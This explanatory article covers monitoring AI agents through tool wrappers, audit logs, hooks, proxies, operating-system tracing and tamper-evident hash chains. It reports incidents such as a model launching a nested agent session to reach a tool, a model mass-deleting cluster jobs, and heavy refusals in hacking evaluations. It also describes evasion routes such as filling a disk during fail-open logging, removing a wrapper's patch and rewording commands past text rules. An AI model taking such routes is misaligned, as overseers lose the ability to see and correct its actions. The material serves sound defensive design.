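# Monitoring an AI agent's tool use with wrapped tools and audit logs read afterwards

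## What it means to monitor an agent through its tool calls

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results until it finishes a task. It acts on the world through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database connection. Monitoring an agent through its tool calls means recording each use of a tool and examining the records, often days or weeks later, for actions that the people responsible did not want. Any organisation that runs agents can do this, but AI developers have a particular reason to. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, developers increasingly rely on agents for internal work, including safety research and model training. They worry that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims they did not intend, could use its access for sabotage.

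### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent produces only text, and a program around it, called the scaffold (or harness), runs the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model then writes either a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is often the code that the agent has changed on the machine, which the final message briefly summarizes.

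Tool calls have a regular form. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists a unique identifier, the tool's name and an input object that must follow a schema, a fixed description of the fields the tool accepts. The identifier links the request to its result. Bolin's example from Codex has the same parts. It shows a call to a tool named "shell" with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, followed by a separate entry with the same identifier and the file's text.

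It takes little to follow an agent at work, as an invented example illustrates. A programmer asks a coding agent why a test has been failing since the last upgrade, and the agent makes three tool calls.

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | shell | `cat requirements.txt` | list of 18 software libraries with version numbers |
| 14:02:19 | shell | `pytest` (runs the project's tests) | 41 tests passed, 1 failed |
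| 14:02:40 | web request | address of one library's release notes | text of the page |

The model then answers that the new version of the library has renamed a function. From these three rows alone, a reader can tell that the agent read one file, started one program and contacted one outside server. Once a row also names the agent, it is an audit record, which is the stored entry for one tool call and shows who called what, when, with which arguments and with what result. The code that writes these records is called a tool wrapper. It sits around the tool and records each call before passing it on.

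### What a tool call shows and what it leaves out

Tool calls are a natural place to observe an agent because the model has few other ways to affect anything. It can describe sending an email or writing a file, but it needs a tool to do either, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. Tool calls also have named fields, so a computer can search a million of them for a particular file path or web address without interpreting prose.

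An agent can cause harm without a tool call if a user follows bad advice in its final answer. Some tools also run outside the operator's program. Anthropic's servers run web search, web fetching and code execution, and the operator's program usually receives a record of each operation only afterwards. A wrapper in that program can copy the record but cannot stop the call.

A bigger omission is what programs do after the agent starts them. In the invented run, `pytest` executes whatever code the test files contain. That code might delete a directory or leave a process running that contacts a server an hour later, but the record would contain only the word `pytest` and whatever the program printed. Real agents start programs that have far more freedom than a test suite. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that launched a second coding-agent session from inside its own so that it could reach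 a command-line tool.

Tool calls also leave out the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much this matters, using 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In each, a monitor (here another AI model) had to work out some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent had cheated or relied on a planted hint. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate, so random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Monitors that saw only tool calls and final answers had middling scores. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, scored significantly higher, and monitors that saw everything scored higher still.

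Some of those tests are about why an agent's behaviour changed, which can easily be unclear from its actions. The tool call is better evidence of whether an agent deleted a database than any amount of reasoning about it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against inferring intent from tool calls than against using them to establish what happened.

Records of tool calls also often omit who authorised them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes. Forty clearly described the tools through which the agent acted, and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But the study points out that knowing an agent called a service does not establish who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies and found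 that logging systems commonly keep inputs and results, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. A system can copy inputs and results as they pass through it, but it records permissions only if someone decides to attach them to actions.

### Audit records, transcripts and the timing of review

The transcript contains much of what an audit record lacks. It is the full log of one agent run, including the instructions, the model's text, any recorded reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. Audit records from many wrappers go into an audit stream, an ordered sequence stored where the agents cannot alter it. Because the stream covers every agent, an investigator can search it once to find which agents contacted a certain server in March, then read those agents' transcripts to learn whether a user had asked for the contact.

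Even a complete transcript may not include the model's reasoning in readable form. Bolin's example shows that Codex receives a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A customer who saves everything that passes through the scaffold can therefore read the summary but not the reasoning itself.

In offline monitoring, people or monitor models review actions after the agent has carried them out. A blocking monitor runs before an action and can stop it, but it delays each call it checks. It also has to decide using only what has happened so far, which is not enough to tell whether the agent is following some rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. Payment may properly come months later, so no single tool call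 breaks the rule, and an auditor needs a long history to see whether the agent is following it.

By the time someone reads the log, any harm has already happened. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relies on later review for actions that its monitors would probably detect and whose damage is either reversible or small compared with the benefit of catching the model. Staff can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but they can't undo the posting of a password on a public website, because strangers may already have seen it.

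Quick offline review can still stop a bad run early. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the activity is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects the alerted teams to pause it unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The first 30 minutes start when the system surfaces the activity, not when the agent acts, so the detection lag (the time between an action and its discovery by the people responsible) can exceed 30 minutes.

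### Where the practice comes from

Audit logs come from computer security, where they record who did what on a system so that investigators can check after an incident. An intruder who can edit the log can erase the evidence, so security engineers developed tamper-evident logging, which makes later changes detectable. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bases its agent records on that work and includes events other than tool calls, such as when a scaffold condenses an agent's history to save space.

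Tracing came from software engineering. Each operation in a large system writes a timed entry, called a span, that points to the operation that started it. Engineers can use these pointers to rebuild the path of one request through many programs. Several of the systems that Wang and colleagues survey use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, and treat each model call and tool call as a span.

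The practice of reading long records of what agents did developed in evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Evaluators usually publish a pass rate, the share of tasks solved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, went further and studied 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at 71 hacking exercises. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, nearly every message was a refusal to take part. The model typically entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted those attempts as failures, although they didn't show whether the model could have solved the tasks. In this case, the tool calls alone would have revealed the problem if the log included their arguments. A log of only tool names and times would have shown an unusual number of submissions,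 but not the reason for them.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for reading an agent's logs as well as its score. A score can misstate ability, for example when an agent finds the answers online or fails because of a faulty tool. Even an accurate score may not predict how the agent will do outside the test, and an agent can take a harmful step on the way to a good result. The paper's example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Its usual measure, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all five attempts. Log analysis revealed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's own policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 across 13 models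 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the discarded half. Broken tasks and very hard tasks would both produce a score that low, and the search had begun with tasks that almost every agent failed. The conclusion therefore depends on Kirgis and colleagues' manual check of each question.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not make log reading unnecessary, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. To evaluators who hold that only outcomes matter, they reply that a test exists to predict later behaviour, which depends on how the agent got its result. The objection that matters most for monitoring is that AI models have to read the logs, which costs money, and that these models make mistakes of their own. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting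 well over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but it does not establish how well any particular model reads logs, so they ask evaluators to check the model's labels against human ones.

Their advice on searching for rare and serious events also applies to monitoring. A search for something like a coding agent deleting a database should be designed above all to avoid misses, since false alarms do little harm when people can check the few hits by hand.

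### From the call to the reviewer

People recognise an agent's harmful call only if six steps all succeed. A wrapper has to record the call, the record has to reach safe storage, and the storage has to keep it until somebody looks. The search then has to select the record for reading, a monitor has to flag it, and a person has to see the flag and judge it correctly. If one step fails, the later steps cannot make up for it, because each works only on what it receives. If each step succeeds for nine in ten of the harmful actions that reach it, people recognise about 53 in a hundred.

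*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways recording can fail. A call may leave no record, which lowers coverage, the share of all agent actions recorded in the audit stream. Or the record may have too little detail to be useful, as when a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. Storage works only if the agent cannot interfere with it. Anthropic's April report relies on saved evaluation logs for later investigations, but only "absent tampering". Records also last only for the retention period, after which the operator deletes them. If that period is 30 days, a search on day 31 cannot find what happened on day zero.

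Both of the large developers that publish on the subject have failed to select all the relevant runs or transcripts for review. Before August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other runs in which models used tools. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 stored transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems. It found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

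A flag is useful only if it reaches someone. Anthropic's April report describes two occasions when Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but a second filter, meant to spare human reviewers from false alarms, kept the flags from the reviewers, probably because Anthropic had built it to prioritise the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

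## How a tool wrapper records a call

A tool wrapper takes the same inputs as the tool it wraps and returns the same output, so a programmer can add one without changing the model or the rest of the scaffold. In between, it makes two log entries for every call. How useful these entries are to a later reader depends on seemingly minor choices, such as whether the wrapper makes the first entry before or after the tool runs.

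### One call, step by step

Ten lines of pseudocode are enough for a minimal wrapper:

```
function wrapped_call(agent, tool, args):
    id = new_unique_id()
    save(id, "attempted", agent, tool.name, args, now())
    try:
        result = tool.run(args)
    catch error:
        save(id, "finished", "error", error, now())
        return error
    save(id, "finished", "ok", result, now())
    return result
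```

Suppose an agent calls the shell tool to delete a directory of old backups. The wrapper creates an identifier, such as 7f3a, and saves an "attempted" entry with the agent's name, the tool, the command and the time. Once the storage confirms the write, the wrapper runs the command. When the command ends, the wrapper saves a "finished" entry under the same identifier, with either the output or the error message. It then returns the output to the scaffold. The two entries form the call's audit record.

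The wrapper should create its own identifier for each call instead of relying on the one in the model's tool call. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, notes that a weak model may send blank or duplicate identifiers, and that a retried reply may reuse the identifiers of the attempt it replaces. Matching results to calls by their order also fails when an agent runs several calls at once and a later one finishes first. The wrapper can store the model's identifier beside its own so that a reader can find the call in the transcript.

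The pseudocode allows only for success and error, but real calls can end in other ways. *Metis* (Yu, 2026), which describes a program that runs agents' tools, lists nine ways a call can end, including a refusal under the permission rules, a cancellation before the tool starts and a crash inside the tool. The program attaches a result to the call's identifier in every case, as long as the program itself keeps running. *Agentao* (2026) similarly requires its own scaffold to record the permission decision for every attempted call and to add start and end entries for every call that runs.

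A logger can easily miss failed calls by accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a user's program after each tool call, but it uses one event for calls that succeed and another for calls that fail. The logger released with *Bistable by Construction* (2026) at first registered only for the success event, so it did not record failed commands. If an agent had tried five times to open a password file and failed each time, a reviewer could not have learned of it from that log.

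A "finished" entry can also come too early. When an agent starts a background job in Metis, the tool returns a confirmation immediately, so the result shows only that the job started. For long calls that keep the agent waiting, *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a wrapper that sends progress events under the call's identifier, each with the work done so far, the current phase and the time. This adds less than 1% to the length of a realistic call. In the paper, these events are meant for the system that serves the model, but an auditor could use them to see how far a job had got before someone stopped it.

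### When the program crashes partway

A simpler wrapper would write a single entry after the tool returns, containing both the arguments and the result. If the process crashed after the shell had deleted the backups but before the wrapper saved the entry, the log would have no record of the deletion. Such a log is most likely to lack the most disruptive calls, because a command that fills the disk or stops every program on the machine can also prevent the wrapper from saving its entry.

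Database engineers long ago addressed this problem with write-ahead logging, in which the database saves a description of each change before making it. *LogAct* (2026) applies the idea to agents but notes that a database log has a fixed structure that lets the database undo or repeat a change, whereas an agent's action can be any piece of code. Investigators can therefore use the early entry to see where to look, but it gives them no general way to reverse what happened. *L3M* (2026), another scaffold design, also stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process.

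Even then, a crash can leave an "attempted" entry with no "finished" entry, and the command may have run completely, partly or not at all. *Nexus* (2026) reproduced this situation with a six-stage task. The experimenters stopped the agent's process after an outside service had stored the third stage but just before the agent recorded it. Without a journal, the restarted agent repeated the earlier stages. With a journal that paused at the unknown result, the service still held exactly three entries when a caller intervened and chose to retry. The journal prevented a blind repeat, but it could not show whether the third stage had taken effect.

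Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the same problem on a larger scale. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) Xu replayed 96 saved model responses against a small test database and injected ten kinds of fault, in 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. The database kept its own record of what happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler designs each carried out the action more than once in 117 cases, and the full design never did. Such repeats matter to an auditor because they can turn one intended payment into two.

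Xu also removed parts of the full design to see what each contributed. In one comparison without the ledger of attempted and completed actions, all 170 actions changed the database but left no completed entry in the program's own records. That result is almost true by definition, because the ledger is the part that makes those entries. A more informative trial kept the ledger but dropped reconciliation, the step in which the program checks the database to find out what happened. The outcome stayed ambiguous after all 100 crashes that followed a change. An audit stream can therefore narrow the question to one command at one time, but somebody still has to check the system the command acted on.

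All this slows a program down. The full design completed about one-seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest one. A design that saved its permissions and log durably, but kept no ledger, ran at about half the speed of one that kept everything in memory. But Xu's trials did not call a model. A real agent waits a second or more for the model before each action, so a few milliseconds of disk writing would take up a much smaller share of its time.

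### Where the wrapper can sit

The pseudocode assumes that the wrapper is a function in the agent's own program, but the same record can come from elsewhere. A survey by Wang and colleagues compares 16 studies of agent logging, most of which build the logging into the agent's program or framework. Four record at an outside boundary, and only two of those combine the outside view with detailed context from inside.

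| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function in the agent's program | Name, arguments and result of each wrapped tool | Tools that nobody wrapped; later actions of programs that a tool starts | The programmers, or an agent that can edit the program |
| Hook offered by the scaffold | Each event that the vendor exposes, including the use of built-in tools | Events that the vendor does not expose | Anyone who can edit the hook settings |
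| Proxy or gateway before the tool server | Every call that passes through it, from any agent | Tools built into the scaffold; servers that the agent reaches directly | Anyone who can change the agent's connection settings |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including those of child programs | Actions on other machines; the reason for an action, unless it also records the model's text | An administrator of the machine |

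A function in the agent's program is the best place to record what a call meant, because it receives the arguments before anything translates or encrypts them. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) installs such a function with two lines of code. These lines patch the libraries the program uses to communicate with the model, so that AEGIS can inspect each tool call in the model's reply before the program carries it out. AEGIS works with 14 agent frameworks. It misses any call the program makes without the patched library. If the agent can run code inside the same process, that code might also remove the patch.

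A hook is a point at which the scaffold runs a program the operator chooses, so the operator doesn't have to modify a scaffold that someone else wrote. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the search-software company used hooks to log its own developers' use of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor passes the hook program a description of each event, such as a shell command about to run or a file edit just made. For some events, Cursor also waits for the program to return "allow", "deny" or "ask".

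Hooks can fail without an error message, as Elastic found with Cursor. Cursor split the path to the hook program at any space, so a program stored in a folder with a space in its name never ran. Cursor also read its hook settings only at start-up, so no records arrived until developers restarted the editor, even though Elastic's deployment software had reported success on every machine. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks at any time, so Elastic treats a machine that stays active but stops sending events as a warning sign.

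Proxies became practical when agents began to share a common way of calling tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tool servers, which are programs that offer tools such as a database search. The scaffold requests a server's list of tools, then sends it calls in a standard format. An operator can direct the scaffold to a proxy that behaves like the server, records each message and forwards it to the real one. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) built a proxy of this kind for agents on a developer's own computer.

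An ordinary network gateway is a poor substitute for a proxy, as the security company Kovrr's *inside the tool call and who can see it* explains. A local tool server usually exchanges text with the agent on the same machine, so nothing crosses the network. Calls to a remote server do cross it, but they are encrypted, so a conventional gateway records little more than the server's name. A proxy can read the messages only if it is one end of the connection.

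Even a well-placed proxy records only calls to the servers behind it. Elastic found more than 300 different MCP servers in use among its developers, and 86% of them had only one or two users each. Before the logging began, the company's list included only the servers people remembered to mention. An agent may also be able to do the same thing in more than one way. For example, it can edit a file through an MCP server, where the proxy records the change, or through a shell built into the scaffold, where the proxy does not.

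Recording at the operating system level avoids that problem on a single machine. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small, safety-checked programs to the core of the operating system. It records when the agent starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection, and it tracks every program that those programs start. In the earlier `pytest` example, AgentSight could record the processes and file operations that a tool wrapper would miss.

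Such events are hard to interpret alone, because writing a file looks the same whether or not a user asked for it. AgentSight therefore also copies the agent's exchange with the model while the encryption library holds it as plain text. It connects the two streams by checking which process started which, which events occurred within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and which file names or commands appear in both. In one staged attack, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page containing hidden instructions to send a system password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed them to a second model, which identified the attack, though a single staged test doesn't establish a detection rate.

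Zheng and colleagues report that AgentSight slowed three tasks by an average of under 3%. The slowdown was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. A bigger limitation is that AgentSight records only what happens on the local machine. If an agent asks a remote service to delete a customer's account, only a connection and some encrypted data are visible to the operating system. A wrapper around the tool would give a better record of the deletion.

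### When recording fails

If the storage is full or unreachable when a wrapper tries to save an entry, the wrapper can either fail open, letting the call proceed without a record, or fail closed, refusing the call. The pseudocode above fails closed at the "attempted" entry, because an error in `save` ends the function before it reaches the tool. By the "finished" entry, the tool has already run, so an error there only keeps the result from the agent, which may conclude that the call failed and make it again.

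Elastic decided to fail open because it believed developers would uninstall anything that slowed them down. Cursor also fails open by default. If a hook program crashes without returning a response, the action goes ahead unless the operator has set `failClosed`. Elastic's program returns "allow" before it writes the record to disk, so a shell command can start before its record exists, even though Cursor sends the command to the hook in advance. Setting `failClosed` would probably not change that, because Cursor would already have received "allow" when the write failed. To block actions that can't be recorded, Elastic would also have to return "allow" only after the write succeeds.

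Suppose agents make 10,000 calls a day and the log is unavailable for 0.1% of them. A wrapper that fails open would lose ten records a day, and one that fails closed would halt ten calls. If the outages are random, a given harmful call has only a one in a thousand chance of going unrecorded, and few operators would halt work to avoid that risk. But an agent that can fill the disk can choose when an outage happens. If the wrapper fails open, the agent could then make calls without being recorded, whereas if it fails closed, the agent would only halt its own work.

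Failing closed also causes problems. Xu's full design would not mark an action as complete until it had saved evidence of it, and when Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. Some actions may already have changed the database by then, so staff had work left to do and could not be sure the database was unchanged. By contrast, refusing calls that lacked valid permission stopped all 100 unauthorised actions that the simplest design let through, with no measured loss of speed.

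An operator can set different rules for different tools. It seems reasonable to fail closed for reads of passwords and keys and for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and outgoing email, and to fail open for most other file reads. On Elastic's machines, file reads outnumber shell commands by about four to one. Elastic makes outages rarer by having the hook program write to a file on the developer's machine, which separate software later copies to central storage. A network fault then delays the records without losing them, but the developer can edit the file until it is copied.

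### What AEGIS and AgentWall measured

AEGIS and AgentWall add a blocking monitor to the wrapper. AEGIS extracts all text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as inserting commands into a database query. It then applies the operator's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A held call pauses the agent for up to five minutes. AgentWall applies a list of rules to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

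Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS with 48 attacks based on techniques from published security lists and benchmarks, and it blocked them all. Three attacks hid the harmful text deep inside nested arguments. One of these was nested 50 levels deep, and AEGIS, which reads only 32 levels, treated the call as suspicious because it could not read all of it. AEGIS also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries containing "or" conditions.

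Over 1,000 timed calls, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A chart in the paper shows slightly different values, including a median of 8.1 milliseconds. The measurement includes a round trip to the AEGIS server, which ran on the same machine, so a server on another machine would add network time. The delay is tiny compared with the one to 30 seconds that Yuan and colleagues give for a typical model reply.

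Aravind's evaluation of AgentWall consists of 14 tests, including reading a private key, deleting a database table and listing a directory. One test sent 35 commands against a limit of 30 per minute, and AgentWall refused the last five. AgentWall gave the expected decision in 13 of the 14 tests. The exception was a command to delete the folder `/tmp/test`. AgentWall should have asked the user, but it refused the command because the start of it matched a rule against deleting everything under `/`.

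That error was on the safe side, but matching text can also let a forbidden action through. An agent could delete the same folder with a short Python script that contains none of the forbidden words, and the 14 tests include no such rewording. AgentWall's decisions took 0.198 milliseconds on average, but this covers only the check against the rules, so it is not comparable with the figure for AEGIS.

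Tests of this size can show that the software works on the listed cases and is fast enough to use, but they are weak evidence of how often it would fail in service. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of what an agent might try, blocking all of them would be statistically compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. The sample was not random, because Yuan and colleagues built both the patterns and the attacks around known techniques. Thirteen correct decisions out of 14 are compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the mix of calls. If 1.2% held for an organisation whose agents make a million calls a month, its staff would face 12,000 false alarms a month.

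A complete log matters more for later review than blocking does. AgentWall's log contained all 50 decisions from its test session, which is encouraging, but neither that session nor the tests of AEGIS included a crash or a full disk. Each AgentWall entry records the time, the tool or command, the decision, and whether a rule or the rate limit produced it. A reader could therefore see that AgentWall allowed a command, but not what the command returned.

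### Wrappers that feed an audit stream

No AI developer or evaluator seems to have published a complete design in which a monitored wrapper feeds an audit stream that staff search over a fixed past period. Elastic's account comes closest. Its hook program, about 280 lines long, adds a line to a local file for each event. Existing collection software sends the lines to a central database, and the hook program deletes local files after 30 days. Elastic began the rollout in May 2026 and in the first two months collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. There were fewer calls than events, because a shell command can produce one event before it runs, one after and one for the completed tool call.

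Elastic's staff can search for machines where an agent read a certain kind of key file in the past week. The company's published queries do not set a time period, so the analyst chooses one each time. The program does not record file contents, prompts or model responses. Elastic left these out for privacy, which helped it win its developers' acceptance, but investigators cannot use the records to find out what the agent's user asked for.

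AI developers have described parts of such a system. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that after each session of its internal coding agents, OpenAI has a model read that session's tool calls and reasoning and send suspicious cases to people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. If it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic separately ran automated monitors over stored transcripts of recent internal evaluations to look for escapes that had already happened.

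## How records become an audit stream that can be trusted

Months after a call, an investigator may need to put a wrapper's entries in order, combine them with entries from other wrappers and show that nobody has changed them. This works only if the wrapper records the necessary information when it writes each entry, because much of it, such as which permission an agent used, is hard to recover later.

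### What one record contains

Suppose an operations agent asks a second agent to clear out old backups, and the second agent deletes a directory. The table shows the full record of that deletion in an invented system. It pairs each field with a question that an investigator could not reliably answer without that field.

| Field | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | 7f3a | Do two entries describe one call or two? |
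| Time (UTC) | 3 November 2026, attempted 14:02:41.318, finished 14:02:41.902 | Did the deletion come before or after staff cancelled the job? |
| Agent | cleanup-agent-3 | Which agent should staff pause? |
| Session | s-8841 | Which transcript contains the instructions behind the call? |
| Parent agent | ops-agent-1, acting for user-123 | Who gave the agent this job? |
| Tool | shell on machine db-02 | Where did the command run? |
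| Arguments | `rm -r /backups/2024` | Which files did the agent try to delete? |
| Result | finished without an error | Did the command succeed? |
| Permission used | delete files under `/backups`, valid until 15:00 | Was the agent entitled to do this? |
| Policy decision | allowed by rule 14 | Did a check approve the call, or did no check run? |
| Software version | model version, scaffold 2.1.0, wrapper 1.4.2 | Did the behaviour begin with an update? |
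| Sequence number | 212 (attempted), 213 (finished) | Is an entry missing? |

The log stores the "attempted" and "finished" entries separately because nobody should change an entry once it is saved. The table combines them, as a search tool might.

The permission and the policy decision can disagree, so the record needs both. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a user may request something the operator's policy prohibits, and that an agent with a valid credential may still lack authority for a particular request. A record of the permission alone would make the deletion look proper even if a rule should have stopped it, and a record of the policy decision alone would not show whose authority the agent had used.

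The recorded software version also helps investigators judge how reliable the log is. If staff discover that wrapper 1.4.2 did not record failed commands, they can find every session that used it and treat those logs as incomplete.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard record with twelve required fields. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The required fields do not include the parent agent or the permission. A separate "delegation" record identifies the agent that receives a task, and an optional field gives the type of credential, such as an API key, but not what the credential allows.

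One compulsory field records whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. This matters because an entry written afterwards cannot prove that a check took place in time. But the field can be wrong. In Sharif's worked example, an agent transfers £500, and one of the six resulting records is labelled "pre_execution", meaning that the recorder wrote it before the agent called a sanctions-screening service. Yet the record includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which was not available until the call ended. This is presumably a slip, but none of the checks the draft prescribes would catch it.

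Even an accurate record can look harmless on its own. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which hidden instructions in a problem report lead an agent to send a file of cloud passwords to an outside server, much as in the attack staged to test AgentSight. Because the agent has the developer's permissions, every call in the log seems legitimate. An investigator could still find the cause from the order of events, since the agent read the report just before it opened the password file.

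### Joining records from many wrappers

The order is harder to establish when several agents share the work. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company's log might record a successful booking without showing which agent left out the word "cheap".

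One proposal is to send identifiers with every request. A trace identifier stays the same throughout the job, a parent identifier points to the event that led to the current one, and a list shows on whose behalf each agent is acting. In the proposal's sample records, a user's request has the identifier int-001. It leads to act-456, in which agent-42 creates a calendar event, and that leads to del-789, in which agent-42 lets a sub-agent send email until 10:30. An auditor can follow the parent identifiers back from the sub-agent to the user, even if a different organisation stores each record.

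Another sample shows a user approving a wider permission at 10:02, from reading a calendar to reading and writing it, but agent-42 created its calendar event at 10:00. Kühlewind and Birkholz meant the samples to illustrate different formats, not to form a single history. If real records looked like this, though, an auditor would have to consider whether the agent had acted without permission or one machine's clock was wrong by more than two minutes.

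Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. Sharif's draft requires operators to synchronise them and to raise an alert if one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. It also suggests using delegation records to line up the histories of different agents. Suppose the operations agent hands over the backup job at 14:02:40.0 by its own clock and gets the answer at 14:02:44.1, while the cleanup agent's records of the job run from 14:02:39.7 to 14:02:43.7. The cleanup agent's clock must be at least 0.3 seconds behind the operations agent's, because it cannot have started before the request, and at most 0.4 seconds behind, because it cannot have finished after the answer arrived. An investigator can therefore correct the cleanup agent's times to within a tenth of a second. Relying on times alone is a last resort for events that no identifier connects.

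Records can also arrive twice. A wrapper that receives no confirmation for an entry will normally send it again, although the first copy may have arrived. The storage can discard a copy that matches an existing entry exactly. If two entries have the same identifier and sequence number but different contents, staff need to find out why, since the cause could be a software fault or an attempt to replace evidence. Removing duplicates does not hide a repeated call, such as a second payment of the same invoice, because each call has its own identifier.

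Records often arrive late when a wrapper first writes them to a local file, as Elastic's hook program does. If a developer closes a laptop on Friday, Friday's last records may not reach central storage until Monday. The storage should therefore save each record's arrival time as well as the time of the call. Staff who have already searched Friday's activity can then find the late records and add them to their results.

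Sequence numbers show when an entry is missing. Each wrapper numbers its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on, so if the storage has entries 212, 213 and 215, entry 214 is late or lost. Random identifiers alone would not show the gap. Sharif's draft instead includes in each record the identifier of the previous one, so if a record is missing, the next record refers to an identifier that is not in storage.

Neither method can reveal a missing final record, because nothing comes after it. Sharif recommends a closing record that states how many records the session produced. If an agent crashes before producing one, the monitoring system should create a substitute, but it can count only the records that reached it. A wrapper could reduce the problem by regularly reporting its latest sequence number, even when it has no calls to record. Its counter also has to survive a restart, or the storage will receive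 two entries numbered 1, with no way to determine how many came between them.

### Making changes visible

A hash chain is one way to make a log tamper-evident. It relies on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's draft, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

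Each hash in the chain covers both the new record and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) joined with record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

A toy hash function shows the effect with numbers small enough to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The records are payments of £120, £500 and £75, and the starting value is 3. The hash for record 1 is 31 × 3 + 120 = 213. For record 2, 31 × 213 + 500 = 7,103, so the hash is 103. An intruder then changes record 2 from £500 to £50.

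| Record | Original payment | Original hash | Altered payment | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 213 | 120 | 213 |
| 2 | 500 | 103 | 50 | 653 |
| 3 | 75 | 268 | 75 | 318 |

If the intruder changes only the payment, a checker who recalculates the chain gets the hash 653 for record 2, but the log still contains 103. If the intruder also replaces 103 with 653, the mismatch moves to record 3. Replacing that hash too makes the log consistent again, but it now ends in 318. Only someone who saved the original final hash, 268, somewhere else can detect the change.

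The toy function keeps only the last three digits, so an intruder could change the £500 payment to £1,500 without affecting any hash. SHA-256 is designed to avoid this weakness.

In Sharif's version of the chain, each record contains the hash of the whole previous record. The closing record adds a combined hash of the session, which the draft recommends storing in a separate system. This combined hash does not cover the closing record, so the record count stored there needs other protection, such as a digital signature.

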